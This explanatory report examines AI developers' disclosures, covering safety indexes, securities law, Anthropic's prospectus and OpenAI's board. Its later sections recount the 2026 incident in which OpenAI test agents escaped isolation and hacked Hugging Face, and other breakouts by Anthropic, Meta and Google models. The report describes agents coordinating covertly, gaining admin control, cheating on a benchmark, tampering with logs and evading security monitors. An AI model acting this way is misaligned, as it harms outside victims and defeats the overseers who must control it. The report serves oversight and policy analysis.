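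The expert panel for the AI Safety Index reached broadly similar conclusions. It gave Anthropic's framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+ and Google DeepMind's a C, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had published no framework. The Future of Life Institute, which produces the index, used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, so the agreement adds less support than it would if the two assessments were independent.

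### Public messages and conduct

The AI Safety Index assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Experts graded each company from A to F in the areas they knew, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. Five companies also answered a survey. Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+.

Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, and Meta a D+. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI got a D, and DeepSeek and Mistral a D-. These grades measure more than disclosure. Of the ten indicators, two cover system prompts and behaviour specifications, and others cover incident reporting and how openly a company's leaders discuss extreme risks. But the grades also depend on whether the company answered the institute's own survey, and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until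 scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

The evidence behind the grades is often more informative than the grades. OpenAI published nine reports between February 2024 and February 2026 on how it had disrupted malicious use of its models. Yet it told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident, though the law may require it to do so anyway. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information about threats with one another. In February 2026 the group announced that they had done so, but did not say which companies had shared what.

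The institute also concluded that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't match how the companies do business or which laws they support. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's Sam Altman urged the US Senate to introduce licences and outside audits for AI. In 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

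The institute's evidence shows a similar tension at Anthropic, although its main finding doesn't name the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI at roughly 25%. But in February 2026 the company replaced binding commitments in its safety framework with recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow on its own. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous.

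This is good evidence that outsiders shouldn't rely on such statements to predict what a company will do. It is weaker evidence of dishonesty, because Altman may have changed his mind in two years, and a company may sincerely believe that pausing alone would only help less careful rivals. The companies had also made their earlier promises in public, so the institute could see that they had retreated.

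### What can a score show?

Companies that disclose more aren't necessarily safer. Anthropic got the best grade for information sharing but only a D+ for existential safety, which covers its plans for controlling AI at or beyond human level. Midjourney has the same transparency score as xAI but poses less risk, because an image generator can't break into a company's network.

A developer's total score can also be a poor guide to how much it discloses on the topic a particular reader cares about most. In the 2025 transparency index, Writer scored 72 and OpenAI 35. But on the ten indicators that deal directly with a model's risks and its built-in safeguards, OpenAI earned seven points and Writer four. Anthropic also earned seven, Google three and xAI none. OpenAI's total was low mostly because it withheld information about data, computing power and use, which would matter more to a copyright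 holder than to someone worried about biological weapons.

DeepSeek got an F for risk assessment in the AI Safety Index, which could mean that it ran few tests or that it didn't publish them. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. A company that exaggerated its safeguards could therefore get a better grade than a careful one that published little. Grades for safety and information sharing also tend to rise together, partly because the panel can only give credit for what it can see.

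Small differences between companies' scores on the 2025 transparency index mean little, because scores rose considerably in the final round, when companies could respond to them. AI21 Labs gained 19 points, and the average gain of 9.7 points was nearly twice the gap between Anthropic and Google. Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into the index. The researchers gave companies sample answers, and almost all of IBM's disclosures followed their format. IBM still had to supply the facts, but an equally open company with less interest in the index would have scored lower.

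The individual answers are more useful than the totals because they show which questions a company won't answer and whether a competitor has answered them. Companies sometimes disclose information simply because someone asks for it. An earlier study found that 11 of the 16 companies that had made safety commitments to the Biden administration had published nothing by the end of 2024 about how they protected their models from theft. When Wan and colleagues asked about this for the 2025 index, some companies disclosed their protections for the first time, and eight of the 13 companies earned the point for this question. The eight included Anthropic and Google, which had both cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

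## What do investors and directors learn about a developer's risks?

Investors can sue a company that leaves an important fact out of the document it uses to sell shares, whereas ignoring a researcher's questionnaire only lowers a company's score in an index by a few points. American securities law therefore gives companies a strong reason to disclose their problems, though it exists to protect investors rather than the public. In 2026 two frontier developers, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, sold shares to the public for the first time.

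### When a company has to speak

A private company can keep quiet about most things, but it may not lie to its investors, because the rules against securities fraud also cover private sales of shares. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence doesn't break the main anti-fraud rule. The rule covers falsehoods and half-truths, which are statements that mislead because of what they leave out. A private developer that told investors nothing about its safety tests would probably not break the rule, but one that said it tested every model, without mentioning that the latest had failed, might.

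Large companies used to find it hard to stay private. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, explain that a company once had to register with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) when it reached 500 shareholders. The JOBS Act of 2012 raised the limit to 2,000 shareholders, or 500 who are not wealthy enough to count as accredited investors. Employees paid in shares don't count, and a fund counts as one shareholder however many people invest in it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised more than $50 billion in venture capital in 2025 while still exempt from regular public reporting.

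Public companies file an annual report (Form 10-K), quarterly reports (Form 10-Q), and a Form 8-K within four business days of certain important events. Whether they must include a piece of information often depends on whether it is material. Under a 1976 Supreme Court decision, information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For events that might happen, a later decision requires courts to weigh both probability and size.

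The same flaw in a model is more likely to be material at a small developer than at Google. Suppose the flaw has a one-in-ten chance of costing its developer $10 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion, which is 5% of the value of a company worth $20 billion but less than 0.1% of one worth $1.5 trillion. But courts have refused to set a numerical cut-off for materiality, and a small loss can still be material if, for example, it casts doubt on what the company has told people about safety.

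Since 2023, the SEC has required a public company that suffers a material cybersecurity incident to report it on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident, and its report must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and impact. The US Attorney General can postpone publication to protect national security or public safety.

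This rule would cover the theft of a valuable model. It fits much less well when a developer's model breaks into someone else's network, because the SEC defines an incident by the danger to the reporting company's own systems and the information on them. The victim might have to report the break-in if it were a public company and the damage were material. If a model gave thousands of customers dangerous advice, that would not be a cybersecurity incident.

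Companies can also be sued for describing a past event as a possibility. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed private data for about three years. Advisers inside the company warned that disclosure would attract regulators. Google said nothing, and in its next two quarterly reports it told investors that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court let investors sue over this in 2021, and Google's parent company later settled for $350 million. Lawyers who draft a list of risks now have good reason to mention the ones that have already happened.

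### What public companies report about AI

Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 Forms 8-K that mentioned AI, filed by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. They used a small language model, GPT-5 nano, to classify the tone of the 7,440 filings from which they could extract enough text. It labelled 66.6% positive, 18.4% negative and 15.1% neutral. Most of the filings concerned business deals and financial results, and few dealt with safety.

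The study's summary describes about two-thirds of the filings as "overwhelmingly positive", but the model sorted filings only into positive, negative and neutral, so the study didn't measure how positive any of them were. One would also expect a high share of good news because companies use this form to announce contracts. To show that companies hide bad news about AI in particular, the study would need to compare these filings with filings on other subjects, or use a list of AI failures that companies should have reported and didn't. The companies that matter most here are nearly absent, since OpenAI and Anthropic were private and Amazon, the most frequent filer among the technology giants, made only 14 of the filings.

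The study is more convincing about where companies report AI news. They most often used a voluntary catch-all category on Form 8-K, which suggests that they don't know when an AI event requires a report. Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to publish guidance on when it does, add an item for AI incidents to the form, and require a section in each annual report on how the company uses and supervises AI and which suppliers it depends on. They also want Congress to close the gaps left by the JOBS Act. Each investor in a fund would count as a shareholder, instead of the fund counting as one, and a company would have to register after raising, say, $1 billion privately.

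The proposal for reporting AI incidents is modeled on the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule, which its proponents believe has worked. However, as evidence they cite the rule itself, which can't show what companies did afterwards. The proposal also defines an AI incident by its business impact. A model that misprices loans would count, as would an outage or the sudden loss of a supplier's model. But if a developer's internal model tried to evade its monitors and staff stopped it in time, the event might not affect operations or earnings, and the company would then have nothing to report.

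### Penalties for false claims

Regulators have punished companies for lying to investors about AI, mostly for exaggerating their use of it, a practice known as AI-washing. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had made false statements about their use of AI. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, a listed company, had misled investors about a product that took orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had said the product removed the need for human order-takers, but most orders needed human help.

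The clearest test of the law on private companies came that April, when prosecutors and the SEC charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with raising more than $42 million by falsely claiming that AI completed users' purchases. According to prosecutors, workers in the Philippines and elsewhere made the purchases by hand, and the rate of automation was effectively zero.

Investors also sue over false or misleading statements about AI. Strauss and colleagues count 7 such class actions in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in roughly the first three quarters of 2025. They call this growth "near exponential", but at that rate 2025 would end with about 16, only slightly more than 2024.

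None of the companies in the three SEC cases was a frontier developer. Investigators can also prove that a company overstated a product's abilities more easily than that it understated the dangers. They can count how many orders a machine took, but would find it much harder to show that a developer knew a model was riskier than it said.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially sent the SEC a draft of the document required to sell shares. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that companies may do this to get the regulator's comments in private, provided they publish the document at least 15 days before they start presenting the offer to investors. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. By then the SEC had had nearly five months to read about the company's risks, while the public had 23 days before Anthropic set the share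 price. Some people saw a draft earlier because one leaked in September.

The threat of lawsuits pushes companies to make their prospectuses accurate. If a prospectus misstates a material fact or omits one that the law requires, buyers can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. The SEC doesn't check whether a prospectus is true, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged its accuracy or adequacy.

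About 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing list risks. Investors learn little from the length alone. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose long, wide-ranging lists of risks. Most of these risks are things that could happen, and a company loses nothing by adding another.

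The passages about things that did happen are more useful. Infobae's *Anthropic advirtió a los inversores que su IA es un riesgo* (2026) picks out several, with page numbers:

- Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new base model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft.
- Between 5% and 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers whom it later found to be breaking its usage rules.
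- Four of its models got into other organisations' real systems during security tests, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours.

The training delay and the revenue figure both seem to have been news to outsiders. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year and $16.8 billion in the third quarter, so customers who broke its rules paid it roughly $1.7 to $2.3 billion. No system card or safety framework discussed so far has such a concrete measure of misuse. But the percentage doesn't distinguish a customer who attacked a hospital from one who broke a minor rule.

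Anthropic had already disclosed the test break-ins, describing four such incidents between July and September, although NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* calls them previously undisclosed. The prospectus also recounts how Chinese state-sponsored hackers used the company's coding tool against about 30 targets in September 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Anthropic had published an account of those attacks within two months of detecting them.

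Other passages are general warnings, but some are still informative. Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern its leaders have voiced for years. It warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic accident. It also admits that some of a model's abilities may be discovered only after customers have access to it, as The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* points out.

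Anthropic also warns investors about two limits on its own knowledge. The company measures the pace of its AI-assisted research with indicators that lag behind events, so it might not notice a sharp acceleration until afterwards. Its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline" because they have become better at concealing their objectives, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic had made similar points in its safety reports. Repeating them in a prospectus adds few facts, but it lets investors hold the company to them.

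Investors also learned about the financial risk of caution. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, and that the company concedes its safety measures could slow it down against less careful rivals. Anthropic has also made large commitments to spend on computing power. The table of these commitments was blank in five confidential amendments and the October version. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that an amendment on 2 November gave the total as $895.4 billion, which is more than 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anyone judging whether Anthropic would really hold back a new model needs these figures as much as a shareholder does.

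### What critics think it plays down

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, read the prospectus closely and concluded that Anthropic was trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible. In his view, the company mentions existential risk only briefly, treats misaligned models as a fairly ordinary engineering problem, and plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also notes that Anthropic's central business plan is to have its models help build their successors, and that the company says it would otherwise lose to rivals.

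Part of this criticism is about tone, which is hard to settle. Anthropic did report a costly delay, and warned that it might stop work again if it didn't trust its security. But Mowshowitz has identified a real conflict of interest. A company has to use its prospectus both to warn investors and to persuade them to buy, and fewer would buy if it promised to sacrifice profits whenever safety required it.

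Speaking openly about AI's dangers also carries a legal risk for developers. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors that people may use its public statements about AI risk against it in court. A developer that has said little about these dangers faces less of this legal risk.

The warnings didn't put buyers off. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and they began trading on Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The price was above the planned range of $70 to $78, and the shares ended their first day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The sale raised about $81 billion, the most in history. Investors may still have taken the risks into account, since many were already well known and the price may have reflected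 them. Anthropic must now file regular reports like any other public company.

### SpaceX and OpenAI

One company's disclosures can reveal another's secrets. SpaceX listed in June 2026 and raised $75 billion. Its prospectus revealed that Anthropic was paying it $1.25 billion a month for computing power, while Anthropic's own draft filing was still confidential, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic's prospectus later put its arrangements with SpaceX's AI business at up to $120.5 billion in total, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running.

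Investors in SpaceX may hear less about xAI's models than they would if xAI had listed alone. SpaceX also launches rockets and runs a satellite internet service, and the listing valued the group at about $1.7 trillion. An accident with xAI's Grok would have to be very expensive to matter much to a company of that size. The same is true of an accident with Gemini at Google, which has been public since 2004.

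OpenAI also filed confidentially for an IPO in June, but Sam Altman signalled that it would not go ahead while safety risks were mounting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI plans to wait until 2027, partly to see how the market receives Anthropic. Anthropic's successful sale has increased the pressure on OpenAI to move sooner, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. Until OpenAI publishes its draft, the public can't read what it tells investors about its risks, although the SEC's staff can.

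### What OpenAI's directors had not heard

Shareholders can sell if they dislike what they learn, but at Anthropic they can do little else. A single share controlled by the seven founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees with no financial stake, can elect a majority of the directors. This arrangement should help directors put safety ahead of profit as long as they find out when safety is at stake, but directors mostly learn about a company from the executives they are supposed to supervise.

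In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI, and its members had a duty to the non-profit's mission, not to maximise profit. On 17 November they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, gave examples in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told it he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in other companies. She also said he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so directors could hardly tell how well these worked. Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal later reported that, in one case, Altman told the board that a safety panel run jointly with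 Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4. When Toner asked for the paperwork, she found that the panel had approved only one of them.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the affair for OpenAI, interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale blamed a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board. It found that the directors had acted within their authority but that his conduct had not required them to remove him. It also found that they had not removed him over concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors.

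The last finding is largely compatible with Toner's account. Directors can lose trust in an executive who tells them too little about safety, even if they don't believe that any particular product is dangerous. WilmerHale addressed why the board acted, but the published summary doesn't settle whether Altman misinformed the board about the safety processes. Since OpenAI released only the summary, outsiders can't check the evidence. Toner's account also needs some caution, because she took part in the dispute and had her own decision to defend.

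Company law offers some help. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. According to the lawsuit, the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. The court held that directors must at least try to set up a system to monitor the risks most central to the business. For a frontier developer, these would surely include the behaviour of its models. But the duty is modest, and a reporting system can still fail if the people who report through it leave things out.

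### Harm that shareholders don't pay for

The greatest weakness of relying on investors is that materiality depends on what shareholders could lose, which can be far less than the harm to other people. Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion runs a 0.1% risk of an accident that would do $10 trillion of damage to other people, an expected harm of $10 billion. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so their expected loss is at most $1.5 billion, or 0.1% of the company's value. If the accident would do $20 trillion of damage instead, the expected harm to other people doubles, but the shareholders' maximum loss stays the same.

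Even that maximum assumes that the victims could sue and win. In the most extreme case, investors have no financial reason to weigh the risk at all. Mowshowitz, comparing Anthropic's shares with its bonds, remarks that the two would perform identically if AI killed everyone, so that possibility gives nobody a reason to prefer one to the other.

Courts and regulators can turn a danger to the public into a possible cost for a company and its shareholders, as California's lawsuit against OpenAI and the federal consumer protection inquiries do. Securities law then requires public companies to describe that possible cost if it is large enough. How much investors learn about public risks therefore depends heavily on how much other laws make developers pay for them.

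Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", to cover harms to everyone else. He compared his register of 103 AI harms with Anthropic's prospectus, which mentions people's overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of skills. Some of his own examples show how hard such a statement would be to write, because Anthropic could truthfully leave them out. A Dutch fraud-detection algorithm that wrongly flagged people had nothing to do with Anthropic, and Kenyan workers who labelled disturbing text did so for OpenAI's models.

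Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires its directors to balance profit against the interests of the people its conduct affects. Delaware law requires the company to report to shareholders on this at least every two years, but not to publish the report or have anyone verify it. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the directors' duty, so people who are harmed but own no shares cannot.

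## What did outsiders learn, and when, about the AI agents that broke out of tests in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had removed some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents apparently broke in to look for the test's answers. Both companies later published dated accounts, so outsiders can compare what OpenAI's staff knew on a given day with what everyone else knew.

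### What OpenAI's staff had noticed

On 12 May an agent that lacked a file left a note in a shared internal service, asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, until the service became a message board for agents that were supposed to work separately. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission. At about the same time, according to OpenAI's technical report, a team there noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board.

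A security tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using a message board, but the on-call team advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use crashed the service, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and privately told the software's maker about a flaw the agents had exploited. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

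According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or what it meant that agents were communicating. Different employees had seen different parts of the problem, but apparently nobody had put them together.

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI didn't notice. Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it, and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data.

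On 19 July another alarm alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems. Investigators found credentials for Hugging Face accounts among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its role the next day.

The two sides in the later lawsuit describe this discovery differently. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that, by OpenAI's own account, the company realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's first announcement credited its own security team with the discovery. The technical report partly supports both versions, because OpenAI found the agents in its own network but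 needed Hugging Face's records to confirm what they had done elsewhere. The activity that set off the alarm was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI might have taken longer to find out if the agents had left its systems alone that week.

### What the public heard

OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July. It said that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model" had used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and then broken into Hugging Face to get test solutions. OpenAI described the test environment as "highly isolated" but didn't mention that agents had reached the internet eight weeks earlier, or that it had rebuilt a compromised service two weeks earlier. A reader would reasonably have assumed that this was the first time the isolation had failed.

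Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation but said that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Others wanted more detail. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions the day before.

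Hugging Face soon published a 23-page report. Fortune noted that OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post at the same time. In them, OpenAI clarified that the "pre-release model" was a research prototype it had never intended to release, and disclosed that agents had used accounts on four other services during the attack.

OpenAI shared further findings at a security conference in early August and published its technical report on 26 August, 36 days after its announcement and 92 days after 26 May. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, called the report the company's fullest public account. The report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while OpenAI's summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have".

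### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI also let in investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to control AI systems. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reposts the start of their report. They said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

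*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, a number Willison considered its biggest revelation. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheating, and some tried to tamper with logs. Metz and Stone report that the agents tried to evade automated security checks at both companies but seemed to make less effort to hide from people, which bears on whether human supervision would catch the next case.

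But the investigators mostly examined 7 to 13 July, which OpenAI had defined as the period of the incident. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did during the attack, but much weaker evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June. For those months, outsiders rely mainly on OpenAI's own account, although the company says outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated its key findings.

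According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents routinely and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents at the major AI companies.

### What California alleges

In August, officials began to demand information that OpenAI had not volunteered. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, announced a coalition of 15 states. It said OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July, but OpenAI had described the model as an internal prototype. This is a basic discrepancy, though it may just be loose wording by the officials.

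Published information can help a regulator ask better questions. In a subpoena, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) used OpenAI's post and Hugging Face's report to define the incident, then extended the definition to any other unauthorised access by OpenAI's models in July. This let the office ask about other incidents without knowing what they were.

California opened its own investigation and served a subpoena around the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke the law on unfair competition, and created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a large number of people. No court has ruled on these claims.

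The best-known figure in the case comes from the complaint, which alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Grande (2026), writing for Law360, describes Hugging Face and "at least 80 other cyber incidents", while Attorney General Rob Bonta called Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* points out that the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. An agent that briefly opened a forbidden web page might also count as a loss of control.

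According to the complaint, the same article reports, OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit. If both numbers are right and count the same kind of event, the public knew about roughly a third of the incidents. The state also says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports the state's view that the full extent of the problem remains unknown because OpenAI hasn't answered the state's detailed questions.

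OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he described an "extensive and transparent effort" that included detailed technical and independent reports. He also said OpenAI had worked constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to. The replies quoted in the press do not address the gap between 27 and 80.

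In August OpenAI said publicly that after the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. California alleges that on 20 September an agent escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. It says OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If this is accurate, and the alert was in the most severe category, OpenAI missed its target within four weeks of publishing it. Detection would still have been far quicker than in July.

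The fines may matter less than the publicity. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, and the state also wants the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state's lawsuit draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. Other developers might conclude that publishing less is safer, but the state also accuses OpenAI of withholding incidents, and a company that published less could be more vulnerable to that accusation.

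### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI is right that it was not the only developer to have such incidents. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. Its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, explains that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, so unlike OpenAI's agents they didn't need to break out. Anthropic judged that the models had acted recklessly and discounted signs that the systems were real, but had not tried to conceal what they did. UK government testers reported a separate case.

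CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, the first known breakout by Google's AI. Meta and Google both confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems.

| Company | When the public learned | What the models entered | Sources of the account |
|---|---|---|---|
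| OpenAI | 21 July | Hugging Face, plus accounts on four other services | OpenAI, Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research |
| Anthropic | From 30 July | Outside systems in four incidents | Anthropic |
| Meta | August | One company | Meta's confirmation, reported by CNN |
| Google | September | Three companies | Google's confirmation, reported by The Indian Express |

These dates show when the public learned about each case. To judge which company was quickest to disclose, outsiders also need to know when each company's staff first noticed, which is why the dates in OpenAI's report are so useful. Outsiders can also compare OpenAI's version with accounts by the victim and by outside investigators, whereas the judgement that Claude concealed nothing is Anthropic's own.

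In November, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other advocacy groups filed a separate lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites press reports from October that an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It also alleges that Claude got around a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia.

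### Could earlier disclosure have prevented the attack?

If OpenAI had announced on 27 May that agents in a closed test had reached the internet, Hugging Face would still not have known that it was a future target. It also would not have learned about the flaws in its own software that the agents exploited in July, because nobody had discovered them yet. A general warning to watch for AI agents might have made its staff more alert, but they would hardly have known what to fix.

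A private warning to Hugging Face could have been more useful. Agents had already used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, although OpenAI found no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. If OpenAI's staff had noticed and told Hugging Face, it would have had a reason to search for exposed credentials more than six weeks before the break-in. In July the agents started with 14 credentials that they found in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site, and a search might have found these too if they were already there.

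The best opportunities were inside OpenAI. The alarm on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and staff discovered the compromised service six days before it. A manager who knew about both, and about the internet access in May, would have had good grounds to keep the tests switched off. So would an outside reviewer with a right to see incident logs, who could have asked why testing resumed after only two days. Neither would have needed to tell the public anything. (Whether California's SB 53 required OpenAI to report any of these events is a separate legal question.)

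OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company already used similar monitors for most of its internal coding work, but not for these tests. Its estimate may be optimistic because it had improved the monitors after the incident to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved.

An earlier announcement might have helped other developers more than it would have helped Hugging Face. Anthropic made its first disclosure nine days after OpenAI's announcement, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the news led Anthropic to check its own tests. A warning in May might have prompted the same checks two months sooner.

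Even OpenAI did not know some of the most important information at first. When it went back through its training records, it found that forbidden communication between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, as had attempts to probe the systems around them. The company already had this evidence, but apparently nobody had looked for these trends until after the attack. A duty to disclose known risks would not have revealed them, but a duty to monitor training might have.

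### Concealment, slow recognition or ordinary delay?

The best explanation for the weeks before 20 July is that OpenAI was slow to recognize that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's account of this period is embarrassing, and the company would have had little reason to write to Hugging Face as a worried customer if it had known about the attack. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which would rather admit to confusion than to a cover-up, but even California says in its complaint only that the company "ignored or missed" the signs. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection, and told the public a day later.

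The next five weeks seem to have been mostly ordinary investigation time. Hugging Face published its detailed report within two weeks of announcing the attack, but it was mainly studying what had happened on its own systems. OpenAI had to examine the records of many hundreds of agents and training runs going back to the spring.

The phrase "highly isolated" in the announcement of 21 July was misleading, even if it accurately described how OpenAI had designed the environment and whoever wrote it did not know about the earlier failures. The time an investigation ordinarily takes does not excuse the phrase, because OpenAI's security staff had dealt with the compromised service two weeks earlier.

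The case that OpenAI concealed incidents rests mainly on the later ones. California alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The advocacy groups' complaint cites a BBC report of 23 September about such an intrusion. The delay of about three months could mean that OpenAI concealed the intrusion, or that it found the intrusion only when it searched its records. The gap between 27 public incidents and more than 80 private ones could also be innocent, since some incidents may have been trivial and OpenAI may still have been investigating others. A list of what happened each time, when staff noticed, and when they told the people affected would settle much of this, but California says OpenAI has refused to provide that much detail.

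## What must developers disclose by law?

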